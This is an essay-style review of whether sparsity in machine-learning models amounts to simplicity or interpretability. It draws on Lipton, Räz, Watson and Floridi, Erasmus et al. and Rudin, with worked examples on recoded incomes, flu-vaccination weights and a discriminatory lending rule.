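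A model can be easy to read without being simple in Popper's sense, which means easy to refute. Suppose the lasso selects three features out of 1,000. The reader sees only three coefficients, but the procedure could have picked any of about 166 million sets of three. It therefore had far more freedom to fit the data, and was harder to refute, than a model whose three features the analyst chose in advance.

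Statisticians now often directly measure how freely a family of models can fit data. One measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A rule that answers "yes" whenever sin(ax) is positive has only one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite because any number of points can be placed so that some value of a produces each possible pattern of answers.

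Watson and Floridi describe measures like the number of parameters as syntactic, because they concern the mathematical form of an explanation. They think someone who wants to know why a model gave an output probably cares more about semantic simplicity, which depends on the units of the explanation and what they mean to that person. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton had noticed a similar split between researchers who call a model interpretable if it puts little strain on the reader and those who call it interpretable if each parameter has an intuitive meaning.

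### Recoding two incomes

Suppose a lender scores couples by adding one partner's income, x₁, to the other's, x₂. The score x₁ + x₂ has two nonzero weights. The lender could instead record the sum, s = x₁ + x₂, and the difference, d = x₁ − x₂. This loses no information, because either pair of numbers determines the other. The score is then s, with a weight of 1 on the sum and 0 on the difference. Every couple gets the same score as before, but the number of nonzero weights, or L0 count, has fallen from 2 to 1.

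The new units do not always make a score sparser. A score that uses only the first partner's income has one nonzero weight in the old units and two in the new ones, where it becomes (s + d)/2.

| Score | Nonzero weights on x₁ and x₂ | Nonzero weights on s and d |
|---|---|---|
| Both incomes added | 2 | 1 |
| First partner's income only | 1 | 2 |

Counterfactual explanations and rule lists have the same problem. A counterfactual in which the first partner earns £5,000 more changes one feature if the features are the two incomes, but two if they are the sum and difference of the incomes. A rule list that can use the sum needs only one rule to approve couples whose combined income is more than £50,000. If its conditions can mention only the separate incomes, it needs many rules, which still only approximate the boundary.

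An analyst can define a new feature as the weighted sum of 400 others, call it a "risk index", and report a linear model with one nonzero weight. Nobody would accept this as a simplification, although the number of weights has fallen from 400 to 1. Readers would accept replacing two incomes with their sum, because they already think in terms of household income. Both features are weighted sums, so the difference has to come from what readers know.

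An algorithm that chooses its own units can lower the count this way without anyone intending it. In one autoencoder, for example, the unit for "short" absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

### One unfamiliar feature or ten familiar ones

Imagine two models that predict whether a patient will need intensive care. One applies a weight to a single feature, "component 7", which combines 300 blood measurements. The other adds up points for ten features that every nurse knows, such as age, temperature and smoking. The one-feature model is sparser, but a nurse who reads it can't tell whether the patient's value is plausible or what might change it, whereas she can check each feature in the other model against the patient. But a biochemist who recognises component 7 as a sign of inflammation might reasonably prefer the one-feature model.

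*Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two decision trees trained to recognise handwritten digits. The trees had the same number of nodes, so they were equally simple by that measure. One used features that people can name, such as the number of corners, and the other used the brightness of individual pixels. The pixel tree was much more accurate, though still right only half the time. However, its author could not see why it tested those particular pixels.

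Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Anonymous or heavily engineered features fail this test. He points out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as neural networks, which can start from raw or lightly processed data. A linear model with five coefficients may therefore be short only because its five features are complex.

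Even familiar features can mislead in a short list, because the weight of each depends on which others the model includes. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Suppose that vaccination halves everyone's risk, that there are equal numbers of old and young people, and that 80% of the old but only 20% of the young get vaccinated. If old people have more than 3.5 times the risk of young people with the same vaccination status, vaccination will have a positive weight in a model that uses it alone and a negative weight once age is added.

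| Risk of flu | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old people | 20% | 10% |
| Young people | 4% | 2% |
| Everyone | 7.2% | 8.4% |

A linear model that predicts flu from age and vaccination gives vaccination a negative weight. If the analyst drops age to shorten the model, the weight becomes positive, which makes the vaccine appear to cause flu.

A model with a simple form can also rely on irrelevant features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compared a lasso model with boosted trees on data where the outcome depended only on age and body mass index. When this dependence was made moderately nonlinear, the lasso model began to use irrelevant features to make up for the nonlinear effects it could not represent. The paper preferred the trees even where both models were equally accurate. A person reading the lasso model would have found it easy to follow but would have been misled about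 what caused the outcome.

### Equal counts, unequal difficulty

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since any of them can grow too large to follow. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts this but replies that every kind of model becomes harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows. He therefore treats interpretability as a matter of degree and asks what makes small versions of these models easy to grasp.

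His answer differs between linear models and trees. In a linear model, raising an input by one unit has the same effect in every case, so a reader who has seen the effect once knows it for all of them. With a tree, the reader can't infer from one group of cases how the model behaves for the others, so they have to learn how the tree divides up the cases and then look at the prediction for each group.

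Two formulas with three nonzero parameters each show how much this matters:

- 2a + 3b + c
- 2ab + 3bc + abc

In the formula without products, raising a by 1 always adds 2. In the formula with products, it adds 2b + bc. When b is 1, that is 2 if c is 0 but −2 if c is −4, so the reader can't say how a affects the result without knowing b and c.

Räz identifies four things that affect how well people can grasp a model: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far each input's effect departs from a straight line, and how the inputs interact. A sparsity constraint limits the size and often the number of inputs that matter, but it does not necessarily affect the other two. There is also no obvious way to combine the four into one score. A small tree can contain interactions among several features and still be easy to follow, because the reader answers one yes-or-no question at a time.

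Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) build a model out of bent lines and products of them, then remove the pieces that contribute least. To decide how many pieces to keep, MARS weighs accuracy against a penalty that adds two kinds of complexity, one from using many variables and one from splitting their ranges many times. Räz notes that no theory determines how many splits should count as much as one extra variable, so analysts choose the ratio for practical reasons.

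*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as mainly a feature of a model's form rather than its parameter values. On this view, setting a coefficient to zero helps only because the reader can then drop the term and work with a shorter formula.

### The explanation game

Watson and Floridi doubt that simplicity means anything apart from a particular person's understanding. They regard an explanation as simpler for someone if tests show that she follows it better than another, however many parameters it has. To make simplicity measurable, they describe an idealised game in which Bob helps Alice understand why a black box gave a certain output.

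1. Alice names the output and an alternative, for example why the model read a digit as a 7 and not as a 1. She also chooses the units of the explanation, perhaps curves and edges instead of pixels, and says what decision depends on the answer.
2. Bob translates the black box's inputs into these units and fits an explanatory model, which could be a sparse linear model or a rule list.
3. Alice asks what would happen if the inputs were different, until she feels able to answer such questions herself.

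Watson and Floridi then score the explanation in three ways. Accuracy is how closely Bob's model matches the black box. Simplicity is how few mistakes Alice makes when she predicts the outputs herself. Relevance is the expected benefit of the best decision she can make after hearing the explanation. They keep the scores separate, retain every explanation that cannot improve on one score without getting worse on another, and let Alice choose among those explanations.

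In Watson and Floridi's game, a sparsity constraint is one of Bob's tools, and it is judged by how well Alice performs. This test is close to simulatability, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured by asking people to guess the apartment prices a model would predict. The people who guessed best still tended to accept the model's worst mistake, which shows why Watson and Floridi need the other scores.

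Alice's score would not rule out component 7 either. If a screen displays its value, a nurse can multiply that value by the weight and predict the output perfectly without knowing what the component means. In the game, only Alice's choice of units keeps such features out. Watson and Floridi recognise that choosing the units is the hard part. Even if Bob only has to decide which of 30 existing features to keep, there are more than a billion possible selections, and they think the best way to narrow these down depends on context.

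The game also assumes that Alice can put numbers on her beliefs and preferences and revise them without error. Watson and Floridi defend this as a useful idealisation, like a frictionless plane in physics, and add that "Alice" could be a team of people with software. But such a team might accurately predict the outputs of an explanation that none of its members could follow, and the score would then provide little evidence about human limits.

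*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a more practical test. Survey participants answered multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable moved through a range. The researchers used the answers to estimate how interpretable other formulas would be. An algorithm can use this estimate during its search, as it would a parameter count, but the estimate reflects the participants' average performance, not that of any particular reader.

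### A bank that lends to people who are white or wealthy

Watson and Floridi include relevance because an explanation can be accurate and simple but still leave out what matters. They imagine a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy, in a place where the law forbids discrimination by race but not by wealth.

| Applicant | Decision |
|---|---|
| White and wealthy | Loan |
| White and poor | Loan |
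| Black and wealthy | Loan |
| Black and poor | No loan |

Alice is Black and poor, and the bank refuses her a loan. It tells her the reason was her finances. This is true, since she would have got the loan if she had been wealthy. But she would also have got it if she had been white. Each explanation changes one variable, and each corresponds to a one-condition rule that predicts the bank's decision correctly for three of the four combinations of race and wealth. Sparsity and accuracy therefore give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

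The two explanations lead Alice to different decisions, however. Suppose that suing the bank is worth 10 to her if race was a reason and −5 if it was not, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the explanation about her finances leaves her believing there is a 10% chance that race was a reason, suing has an expected value of −3.5, and she does nothing. If the explanation about race raises this probability to 90%, suing has an expected value of 8.5, and she sues. Watson and Floridi call the bank's answer a case of counterfactual eclipse, because a true but less useful explanation hides the one she needs.

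An explanation limited to one feature must omit part of the bank's rule, which has two conditions. Raising the limit to two would solve the problem here, but explaining a model with fifty reasons would still require a way to choose among them. A search for the closest counterfactual would choose by distance rather than by importance to Alice. DiCE might well list both of the bank's reasons, but it would not rank them by importance to her either.

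The bank also has a motive to give the harmless reason. Lipton warns that people who design explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones, deliberately or not. He compares this to university officials attributing admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper, observes that researchers know little about the consequences of favouring simpler explanations, except that these tend to match the model less closely. In the bank example, the misleading explanation does harm even though it matches the model as well as the alternative does.

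### Explanation without understanding

The last step of the argument, from a simple explanation to understanding, depends on how explanation and understanding are related. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that researchers often confuse the two. Suppose someone says that a steel ball rolled across a table because magnets attract iron and there was a magnet nearby. Adding the distance, the friction and more detailed laws of magnetism makes this explanation harder to understand, but it still explains why the ball moved.

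They apply the same reasoning to a neural network that assesses the density of breast tissue in mammograms. A list of all its weights, together with the numbers that encode one image, logically implies the network's classification of that image. By one standard philosophical account, that list is an explanation, however long it is. In their view, greater complexity can therefore make a network harder to understand but not less explainable. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and a sparse surrogate fits this definition if people find it easier to understand.

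Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this use of the words rather arbitrary. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model already were. They also usually start with a model they want to understand, not an explanation that needs interpreting. The dispute is partly verbal. Watson and Floridi would say that the hundred-layer formula fails as an explanation for Alice, while Erasmus and colleagues would call it an explanation that she can't understand, but neither description makes the formula more useful to her.

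But the distinction exposes a gap in the argument for sparsity. Erasmus and colleagues point out that on most recent philosophical accounts, understanding requires both an explanation and something that doesn't depend on the explanation alone, such as the person's ability to grasp it. If so, no property of the explanation, including its length, can guarantee understanding.

A person can also understand a model without it helping them understand the world. Beisbart and Räz discuss the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that the main obstacle to learning from a model is often weak evidence about how it relates to the world, rather than its complexity. On this view, scientists could learn something about skin cancer from an opaque network if they had good evidence that it responds to real signs of the disease. Anyone can understand all of a four-line CORELS list, but it may describe patterns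 of policing as much as patterns of crime.

### What defenders of sparsity reply

Few defenders of sparsity claim it is the same as simplicity. In their 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and five co-authors write that "sparsity is often one component of interpretability", and that model builders generally don't equate the two. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints chosen for its field. These might include sparsity, a requirement that a prediction only rises with a certain feature, or consistency with the laws of physics. They compare choosing these constraints to choosing a measure of accuracy, where analysts also have many options and nobody expects one to suit every problem.

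Rudin and her co-authors can largely answer the recoding objection, because they recommend sparsity mainly for tables whose features each mean something on their own, such as age or the number of past strokes. Once a specialist has fixed such a list, the analyst can no longer hide 400 features inside a "risk index". If two linear models then use features from the same list, the one with fewer nonzero weights has fewer terms to read and check. But answering this way means accepting Watson and Floridi's main point, because a specialist has to judge what the features mean before the count is useful.

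*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts not only features but also interactions and features whose effect changes direction. The interaction count would distinguish the two three-parameter formulas above, since only one contains interactions. The researchers acknowledge that a model with low counts can still be complex, but believe it will be much easier to interpret than one with high counts. If a model has a few features that never interact and always push the prediction upward, one sentence can describe its general behaviour.

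Counting rules is also more practical than testing people's understanding of every list. A computer can count rules almost instantly, but nobody could ask people how well they understood each of the billions of lists CORELS chooses from. An analyst could therefore let the algorithm find the best lists of two, three and four rules, then ask the people who will use them to predict what each list would do in new cases.
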